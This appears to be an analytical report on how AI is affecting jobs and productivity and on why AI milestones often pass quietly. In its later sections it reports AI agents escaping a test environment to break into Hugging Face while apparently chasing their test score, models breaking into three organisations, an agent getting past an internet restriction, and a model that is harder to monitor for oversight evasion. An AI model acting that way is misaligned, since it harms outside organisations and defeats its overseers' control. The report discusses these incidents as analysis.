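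The timing supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* stresses that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. But its title suggests that remote work and AI may have combined to cause the decline. Once managers had broken junior jobs into written tasks that people could do from home, AI could do those tasks more easily too.

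When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, their gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how many young people had jobs, while Lambert and Schindler measured how new hires were divided between junior and senior staff. If a firm halved its hiring at every level, the junior share of its hires would not change, but its workforce would soon contain fewer 23-year-olds. Lambert and Schindler say their results concern only relative hiring up to 2025 and do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

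Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue against interest rates as the cause because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. The same argument seems to count against remote work, which became common in 2020 and then levelled off. But a single shock could also widen the gap for several years. A group of workers aged 22 to 25 takes four years to turn over completely, so if firms had cut their hiring once in 2022 and then held it steady, the number of young employees would have kept falling until about 2026. If the gap stops growing over the next two years, a single shock will look more likely. If it keeps growing, some cause must still be getting stronger.

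So far the gap has not grown any faster as AI has improved. It widened by between 5 and 6 points a year up to July 2025, and by between 4 and 5 points a year after that. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the payroll figures every month, also publishes annual rates for men and women aged 22 to 25. These are the rates it gave in October 2026:

| Annual change in employment, ages 22–25 | Since November 2022 | Past year |
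|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI fell slightly faster in the past year than before, but it also worsened in the least exposed jobs. For women, the change was much larger in the least exposed jobs. Those jobs hold only about 6 per cent of the workers in the sample, so their figures may be erratic. Still, something other than AI is probably also making life harder for young workers.

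### Unemployment among graduates

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, cite research by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates, though one might expect a large rise if AI were closing off entry-level office jobs. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) gives their unemployment rate as 5.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, using figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. That rate is hard on the graduates affected, but it is far from a collapse in graduate employment.

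Unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that this suggests AI is probably not driving the weakness, because young graduates are much more likely than those without degrees to work in occupations exposed to AI. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* adds that recent graduates were already losing ground to other workers before many firms used AI. Economists writing for the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, found that young workers' prospects differed from older workers' even in jobs with similar exposure to AI, and attribute the difference partly to remote work.

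Studies have produced different results. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) used the US government's monthly household survey and found that unemployment among graduates in occupations more exposed to AI rose by 0.55 percentage points. It also found that those occupations employed more graduates and fewer workers without degrees than before. On that evidence, AI threatens the jobs of young office workers without degrees at least as much as those of graduates.

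The unemployment rate is also a poor way to detect a fall in hiring. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and became a care worker counts as employed, and one who gives up and returns to university does not count as unemployed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in exposed ones, leaving total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds only about 2 per cent lower. About 42 per cent of recent graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, working in jobs that do not usually require a degree. The household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so it can't assign a new graduate who has never had a job.

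Effects are easier to observe among freelancers, because their customers can stop buying overnight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent. Other research found that demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24 per cent while demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, a drop that translators would have noticed immediately but hardly anyone else would have.

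### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do in an occupation, not what employers have done with it. A Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), examined actual use by surveying workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. In late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded, and the study linked their answers to official records of their pay and hours.

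The study compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after the tools arrived. It found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and its estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time.

Denmark had the same fall in early-career employment in AI-exposed occupations as the United States. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots were no more likely to have cut young workers than those that did not. This is the best direct evidence against AI as the cause of the fall, at least up to the end of 2024.

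This evidence isn't conclusive. About 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots on the job even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so the comparison is partly between firms with more AI and firms with somewhat less. A firm might also put off hiring because its managers expect AI to improve, or because a competitor that uses AI has taken its customers. In either case, AI would have reduced employment at a firm that had barely adopted it. The data also end before AI agents became common in offices.

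Work had changed more than pay. Where employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, supplied them and provided training, 93 per cent of workers had tried them and 19 per cent reported saving more than an hour a day. About 17 per cent of users in these workplaces had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their jobs, so their recorded hours stayed the same.

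Humlum and Vestergaard could not test whether workplaces with chatbots had become more productive, because they had company accounts only up to 2022. Their result is good evidence that early chatbots did not change pay or hours much, but it doesn't show whether the chatbots were useful.

### How many firms use AI

In September 2023, 3.7 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The figure was about 18 per cent by November 2025 and 22 per cent by July 2026. The Bureau asked a narrower question in 2023 and the same broader one for both later figures, so some of the rise between 2023 and 2025 comes from the change in wording.

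A rise of 4 points in eight months is about 6 points a year. If that pace continued, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031. Factories took longer to adopt electric motors. But a firm that answers yes may have replaced its whole billing department with AI, or it may have one employee who asks a chatbot to polish emails. The survey also counts a bakery and a bank as one firm each, so it is a poor guide to how many people work with AI.

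Large companies are further along, with 40 per cent scaling up agents in McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*. Yet only 37 per cent of all respondents reported any effect on earnings. The two figures describe different groups, but it is striking that, despite so much activity, the second was no higher than a year earlier.

The second figure doesn't measure how much a company earns from AI, so a company that earned a little in 2025 and a lot in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Profits can also stay flat when a technology works well. If every insurer uses AI to halve the cost of handling a claim, competition may lower premiums until customers receive most of the saving. The economy would be more productive than before, but each insurer could truthfully report no effect on earnings.

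### From code to finished software

Software is the best place to see how much of a gain on individual tasks carries through to finished products, because programmers leave records of both. He and colleagues (2026) found that the number of pull requests per developer at one firm reached 2.09 times its earlier level. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program that a colleague reviews before it goes in. The number of pull requests can rise faster than output, because a developer can split one large change into three small ones. The firm also may not be typical.

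Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but increased releases of finished software to users by only 30 per cent.

This can happen even if nobody wastes time. Suppose that writing code takes 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and that deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing take the rest. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, each release takes 77 per cent of the time it used to, and the team can make 30 per cent more releases. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the team could make only 56 per cent more. The bottleneck formula applies the same reasoning to a whole economy.

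Some of the extra code may also have been useless, or each release may have contained more improvements than before, in which case counting releases understates the gain. But measuring AI's effect by the amount of code people produce gives a figure several times too high for the economy. A release also adds little to output unless somebody wants it.

This also suggests that the gains could grow suddenly. If agents learned to review and test code as reliably as they write it, the remaining steps would shrink and releases would catch up. Employers would have to trust the agents' tests, but they would not need to change their habits much otherwise.

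### Why national figures cannot settle the matter

Even if the effect found in the payroll data is real, it would barely show in national employment, where a change in interest rates could easily hide it. People aged 22 to 25 held about 7 per cent of the jobs in the ADP sample in 2022, and somewhat more than half of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. The divergence between more and less exposed occupations therefore amounts to about 0.9 per cent of all jobs in the sample, and it built up over three and a half years in which total employment rose by 6 per cent.

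Productivity has the same problem. Suppose a quarter of a country's workers were in offices like the best-equipped Danish ones, where about one person in five saves an hour a day. If all the time saved went into extra output, national productivity would rise by only about 0.6 per cent in total. Productivity growth ordinarily varies by more than that from one year to the next.

Other changes arrived at almost the same time as AI. Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, firms were still adapting to remote work, and hiring had been unusually strong after the pandemic. Building an AI data centre also adds to national output in the year of construction, even if the companies that rent it never become more productive, so faster growth during a building boom is weak evidence that the technology works.

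Weak productivity is also hard to interpret, because the J-curve predicts a dip while firms reorganise. Humlum and Vestergaard thought the Danish data looked like such a dip. Brynjolfsson, who helped to develop the idea, believes that the economy is now moving from the investment phase to a "harvest phase" in which the gains appear in measured output. If he is right, the next few years should settle the argument in his favour, but weak productivity would leave it open, because supporters of the J-curve could still say that the gains were delayed.

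*The Capability Transfer* reports that youth unemployment in the euro area was 15.1 per cent in early 2026, up 0.6 points on its 2023 average. It quotes the European Central Bank's view that the evidence is not yet enough to attribute the pattern to AI or remote work.

### What forecasters and employers expect

Experts' forecasts differ widely, and the existing data can't settle which are right. Amodei warned of mass unemployment, while Acemoglu expects a barely detectable gain in productivity. Both forecasts still have years to run, so neither man needs to change his mind because of the figures for 2026.

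Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. Among firms that hire beginners, about three in ten expected AI to reduce that hiring over the next two years, while most expected no effect and only a few expected an increase. On average, managers also expected to hire fewer experienced staff, though the expected reduction was smaller. The researchers had predicted that firms would want more experienced staff to supervise the AI.

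In an experiment within the same survey, Rost and Stephany asked managers to imagine a lasting need for help, some with standardised tasks and others with work that required judgement. Managers were noticeably less willing to use AI in place of a new junior employee when the work required judgement. This suggests that being junior does not by itself make someone replaceable. But juniors have traditionally learned their trade on standardised work, so a firm that gives all of it to machines may struggle to find experienced people in ten years.

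These expectations are not very reliable. Among firms whose revenue was falling and expected to fall further, 42 per cent thought that AI would reduce their hiring of beginners, compared with 28.5 per cent of firms with steadier or mixed prospects. Struggling firms may look harder for savings, or they may prefer to attribute reduced hiring to AI rather than to weak demand. Plans can also change quickly. *The Capability Transfer* cites a survey in which American employers said in the autumn that they expected to hire 2.4 per cent fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring expected to hire 5.6 per cent more.

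### What each view would have predicted

Most of the national figures fit the view that AI would arrive with little visible change. Employment held up, Danish pay and hours barely moved, and most firms could not point to higher earnings from AI. The gap for young workers is harder to reconcile with this view if AI caused it, though most people over 30 could have missed it. Karpathy expects new technology to blend into an unchanged growth curve, so none of these figures would surprise him.

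Kapoor and Narayanan's theory of slow diffusion explains more of the detail. It predicts that the share of firms using AI will rise by a few percentage points a year, that workers' tasks will change before their pay does, and that large gains on individual tasks will lead to smaller gains in finished products. All of this has happened so far. But if AI caused most of the 19 per cent gap, chatbots disrupted part of the labour market within four years of their release, and Kapoor and Narayanan's timetable of decades would need at least one sizeable exception.

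People who expect large disruption mostly mean disruption from AI that can do whole jobs, which few firms had in the years these studies cover. Even so, they would have predicted that young people in automated work would suffer first, and the payroll data are consistent with that. They might also have expected the damage to speed up as agents improved in 2025 and 2026, but it did not. This is only weak evidence against a rapid collapse of entry-level work, because a model that can do half of a job may not affect hiring until it can do nearly all of it.

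Calm figures fit the view that the deepest changes go unseen until late, but they don't support it, because they fit other views too. The way researchers found the youth gap does give it some support. They needed the monthly payroll records of millions of people, and they still can't say what caused the gap. But they published their first results less than three years after ChatGPT came out, which is quick for economics, and a much larger change in employment would be hard to miss for long. Payroll data would not show a loss of control over what AI systems do, or over the institutions that use them.

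## How far the Turing-test precedent extends to later milestones

That little visibly changed when AI passed the Turing test could be a fluke, or could reflect something peculiar to typed conversation. The forecast that AGI will arrive the same way is stronger if other milestones also passed without much visible change.

| Milestone | What people expected | What followed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
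| Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, 1997 | A machine that good at chess would be generally intelligent | People went on playing chess and used programs to practise | News audiences worldwide |
| AlphaGo beats a Go champion, 2016 | Many experts thought it was about ten years off | South Korea promised more money for AI research | A huge audience in East Asia, and governments |
| Machines pass the Turing test, 2022–2026 | An "epochal" year, or human-level intelligence | Universities changed assessments and deception got cheaper, but most routines continued | Researchers at the time, some of the people deceived later |
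| Claims that AGI has arrived, 2026 | Upheaval, great wealth or both | Arguments about definitions, and a few share prices moved | Investors, philosophers and AI researchers |
| AI agents break into real systems, 2026 | Loss of control, according to people worried about AI | Paused training, a shelved model, investigations and a voluntary accord | AI companies, Congress and the White House |

Five cases are a small sample, and people had named all of them in advance as important. A capability that had large effects but that nobody had set as a goal would not appear in the table.

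### Two board games

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue could only play chess, so employers and governments had no decisions to make when it won.

AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. The match had no more effect on office work than Deep Blue's, but within days the South Korean government promised about a trillion won, or roughly $860 million, for AI research. Looking only at daily life would therefore miss the match's effect on the national budget.

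### Announcing AGI

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that AGI already exists. They argue that current language models meet the usual definition of AGI by the standards we apply to one another. According to an article for the university by Erika Johnson, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The "Turing-test level" requires literacy and adequate conversation, and the expert level requires achievements such as gold-medal performance in olympiads. They think language models have reached both. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which they consider an unfair demand because few people make any.

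Philosophers quickly objected in comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin repeated an old argument against the Turing test that a vast table of prepared answers could give all the right replies without being intelligent. Tech Policy Press carried a similar complaint that the AI industry has turned Turing's idea into a design goal and uses fluent language to "forge the evidence".

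The most relevant dispute is about autonomy. Chen and colleagues accept that language models do not set their own goals, but say that intelligence doesn't require it. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter, replied that general intelligence may well require a system to form and pursue new goals, and found their answer much too brief. Whoever is right about the definition, the comparison helps explain why such a milestone could pass quietly, since an oracle's answers change nothing until someone acts on them.

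The companies' claims came in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said the company had once expected a point that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. Brockman concluded that AGI had more or less arrived, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan, who had predicted much the same lack of an agreed point, concluded that AGI was not a milestone.

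Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He had declared this twice before, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but his September post did not mention that condition. According to TechSpot, he had also said on an earnings call that the milestone was senseless. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

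The AGI Society, which runs a long-standing academic conference on the subject, checked the claims against tests that researchers have proposed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Astra's results were impressive but uneven. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. OpenAI had also just announced a possible proof of a famous problem about fluid flow, but a different and more capable model produced it. The society warns against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several.

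For Turing's imitation game, the society's table lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. Apparently nobody hurried to run the test on the newest system, even though passing it was the best-known goal in AI.

### When nothing depends on the answer

For several years, a declaration that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have had at least one definite consequence, the loss of Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology that came next. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this arrangement to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

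OpenAI and Microsoft softened the AGI terms of their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft would keep rights to "post-AGI" models through 2032. A verified declaration could still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's research methods. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the panel was supposed to decide.

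The panel never had to do so. On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the contract again, and Microsoft (2026) published the main terms. Microsoft keeps a now non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applies, and Quartz (2026) likewise concludes that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before working out what either company owes. The full contract is not public, but the inference is sound because the published dates no longer depend on any milestone.

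Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era a little over four months later. Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have triggered an expert review, with Microsoft's rights at stake. By September, a declaration no longer had that effect. Microsoft's stated reasons for the change were simplicity and predictability, and there is no sign that the companies were trying to make AGI arrive quietly. But the change was part of why the announcement passed quietly, so the episode is poor evidence that such announcements are naturally uneventful.

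On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2 per cent, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 per cent. Roytburg suggests that investors either did not believe Huang or had already priced in AGI. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told her that share prices are a bad guide because they reflect too many things, including how much competition will reduce profits.

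Halperin prefers real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract their money. As a rule of thumb, he expects each percentage point of extra growth to add about a point to real rates. If investors expected the economy to grow by 10 per cent a year, real rates would be near 10 per cent. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added very little.

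He also cites research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases and stayed down for weeks. He thinks this suggests disappointment, but fear could also lower yields, since frightened investors buy government bonds. Either way, bond investors don't seem to expect explosive growth soon. Their expectations are better evidence than the mood on social media, but they may be wrong.

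Halperin doesn't think AGI has arrived. The weekend of Huang's post, he asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

### Agents on real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents inside what it believed was a sealed environment. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated for OpenAI, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

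This milestone had consequences within weeks. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After finding that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic stopped outside tests of hacking ability and suspended some of its riskier training. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. The interviewer asked why OpenAI, which had seen the danger coming in February, had not tested its defences earlier. Brockman said the models had only recently become good enough to be much help, but conceded that defenders had lost time.

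In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept them too. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security.

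Later that month, OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering other training and tool use by its most capable models, after an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access. According to Reuters, it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. At the start of October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", and New York's city council questioned people from the AI companies, including some who had recently left.

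Some of this had causes other than the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Astra's release also raised separate concerns. The day before the launch, Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", whereas in 2025 he had described a gentle arrival.

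The response was also weaker than the list makes it seem. OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August and released Astra a week later. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, and Trump promised never to "stifle" AI on the day he signed it. Someone who expects little visible change could fairly say that people talked a great deal and then continued as before. That is harder to say of the September pause and the shelved model, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell.

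### Whether anyone's day changed

Most people had never used Hugging Face, and the break-in did not close their banks or their children's schools. It caused hardly any visible change in their daily lives, and by that measure it resembles the Turing test and the chess match.

This is a good objection to calling the incident social disruption, but a weaker reason to expect later incidents to be harmless. When two airliners nearly collide, the passengers go home unaffected, but investigators still treat the near miss as evidence about the risk to later flights. The agents did real but limited damage while trying to learn about a test, and that aim would not have kept them out of a hospital's systems if those systems had been useful to them.

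The response also helped keep daily life normal, since GPT-6.1 Astra might have reached the public in October if OpenAI had not shelved it. A calm autumn is therefore partly evidence that companies noticed a danger and held something back. An optimist can take comfort that institutions can react in weeks, but that reassurance depends on people becoming alarmed, which is the reaction the Turing-test argument relies on not happening.

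Scott Alexander predicted that nothing would seem scary once a real AI had done it. Contrary to his prediction, companies and politicians stayed concerned for at least three months, although further incidents kept renewing their concern. He may still prove right about the public, who had less reason to follow the story.

### Answering and acting

One possible explanation, which fits the table well at first sight, is that milestones of imitation or examination pass quietly, while systems that act unsupervised do not. Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the Turing test were all examinations. A machine performed under agreed conditions, judges recorded the result and the event ended. The agents at Hugging Face, by contrast, acted on systems belonging to people who had not agreed to take part.

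David Danks, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, draws a related distinction between intelligence and autonomy. He and his colleagues deny that autonomy makes a system more intelligent, but he told Johnson that AI which can affect the world "without being mediated through a human" raises many difficult questions. On this account, AGI could already have arrived, as Chen and colleagues argue, and still have little effect until people let it act.

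Several cases don't fit this explanation well. AlphaGo's victory was a test, yet it prompted a government to act. ChatGPT only answered questions, but its release in November 2022 attracted a lot of attention because anyone could use it. OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test it and launched it as what Brockman calls a "low-key research preview", but so many people tried to sign in that the login system became a bottleneck.

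AI systems can also act unsupervised without the public noticing at the time. The tests in which Anthropic's models broke into three organisations dated back to April, but the public learned of them only at the end of July. If Anthropic had not published its findings, those break-ins might have been milestones that nobody noticed. Future ones may be harder to detect. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline in monitorability serious.

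A better, modified explanation is that a milestone draws a response when it forces a decision on someone who has the power to act and knows what happened. Deep Blue forced no decision on anyone outside chess. South Korea's government thought it had to decide whether the country was falling behind. Hugging Face had to secure its systems and tell its users, OpenAI had to decide whether to continue training, and senators had to decide whether to ask questions. Microsoft would once have had to respond to a declaration of AGI, but under the new contract it no longer has to.

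It is easy to find a rule that fits five cases once their outcomes are known, so this explanation needs testing on new ones. It predicts that an AI system that began to do whole jobs would force thousands of employers to make decisions, while one that passed a harder examination would not. The Turing test would therefore be a fair guide to the public reaction if AGI arrived as a test score, but a poor one if it arrived as a system that could do whole jobs.

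### Self-driving cars as a rival precedent

Andrej Karpathy draws a different precedent from his years working on driverless cars at Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025) reports his warning that fully autonomous vehicles were not about to arrive everywhere. He told Dwarkesh Patel that efforts to build them go back to the 1980s and are still not near completion. By "self-driving" he means driverless cars so widespread that people no longer need a driving licence.

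Driverless cars are a useful precedent because they act without supervision on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part. Under the simple rule that AI disrupts society when it acts rather than just answers, they should have been disruptive. Instead they have arrived over decades, one area at a time, which shows that change can be gradual and still be clearly visible to the people in those areas.

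The delay comes largely from the demand for reliability. Suppose a taxi company runs 100,000 driverless trips a day and 99 per cent go well. That leaves 1,000 bad trips, which no city would accept. If 99.99 per cent go well, there are ten. A demonstration needs only one good trip, so many years can pass between an impressive demonstration and a service that people trust. Halperin's three hours with his playlists suggest that the same gap exists for office work.

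AI agents can cause accidents or carry out attacks even if they are unreliable. If each of 700 agents independently has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into a system, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99.9 per cent. An agent that fails 99 times in 100 can therefore be dangerous as an intruder, even though it would be useless as a claims handler. Developers can also copy software at once, whereas manufacturers have to build each car. Driving is therefore a good precedent for how quickly AI will take over work in which mistakes are serious, but not for how quickly it can cause harm.

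The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a stronger conclusion from driverless cars. He argued that driving is a very low bar for AGI, so AGI cannot arrive before driverless cars do, and that the experts in a book by Martin Ford were therefore, on average, wildly optimistic about its timing. His argument assumes that tasks are difficult for machines in roughly the order people would expect. That assumption looks weak, because language models now solve mathematics problems that almost no driver could solve. Brooks could reply that a system that cannot drive is not generally intelligent, however good it is at mathematics. Chen and colleagues would say that he is confusing intelligence with control of a body, and point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking was intelligent even though he could hardly move.

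### Choosing a precedent

People who disagree about AI can thus pick chess, the car, the dynamo or the atomic bomb (a comparison Kapoor and Narayanan reject as misleading) as a precedent and get a different forecast from each. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can live up to such expectations. They argue that the two camps differ less over the technology than over how history works, including how far ahead anyone can forecast and whether progress accelerates, levels off or stops.

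Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. But he thinks each new technology builds on earlier ones, so the curves join into a single curve that climbs ever faster. A transformationalist who reads the table at the start of this section that way sees Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the Turing test as points on one rising curve, and the quiet so far as its flat early part. A sceptic sees separate machines that each did what they were built to do and then had little further effect.

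The historian Henry Adams's forecast is a warning to the first kind of reader. In 1904 he extrapolated from the growth of coal production to a general law of accelerating progress, which he later extended to thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. No measure in the economic data shows that this happened.

Fisher and Severini are persuasive about long-range forecasts, for which there is little else to go on. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, has partly attributed his worry about extinction to being "mildly depressed". But Fisher and Severini wrote before most of the events in the table, and some of the dispute has since become easier to test. Whatever they believe about coal, people can check whether real interest rates climb or whether incidents with agents become more serious.

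### How far one quiet crossing should move anyone

Some arithmetic helps to show how much the Turing test can prove. Suppose someone thinks the quiet view and the disruption view equally likely, and ignores other possibilities for simplicity. The quiet view gave a 90 per cent chance that machines would pass the test without much visible change. By the standard rule for updating beliefs, which is called Bayes' theorem, the new level of belief in the quiet view is

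0.9 / (0.9 + chance that the disruption view gave to an uneventful crossing)

| Chance the disruption view gave to an uneventful crossing | Belief in the quiet view afterwards |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 20% | 82% |

The uneventful passing of the Turing test counts against people who expected disruption only to the extent that it should have surprised them. It would have badly damaged their theory if they had staked it on the test, but most did not, because they expect disruption from AI that can do whole jobs. Seventy per cent is therefore a more reasonable figure than 20, and may be too low.

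Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong one. If an uneventful milestone has a 90 per cent chance under the quiet view and a 70 per cent chance under the disruption view, six in a row would raise belief in the quiet view from 50 to 82 per cent. That is as much as a single uneventful milestone would raise it if that outcome were very unlikely under the disruption view. But this assumes that the six are independent. Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the Turing test were all examinations, and if that is why they caused little disruption, the second and third add little to the first.

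An eventful milestone is stronger evidence than a quiet one. On the same figures, an eventful milestone is three times as likely under the disruption view (30 per cent) as under the quiet view (10 per cent). If someone's confidence in the quiet view had reached 56 per cent after the Turing test, one eventful milestone would lower it to 30 per cent.

That person now has to decide whether the break-in at Hugging Face was another uneventful milestone. If "uneventful" means that most people's days stayed the same, it was, and belief in the quiet view rises to 62 per cent. If it means that companies and governments did not have to change their plans, it was not, and belief falls to 30 per cent. Two people who agree on every fact about 2026 could still end up 32 points apart unless they had agreed beforehand on what "uneventful" means.
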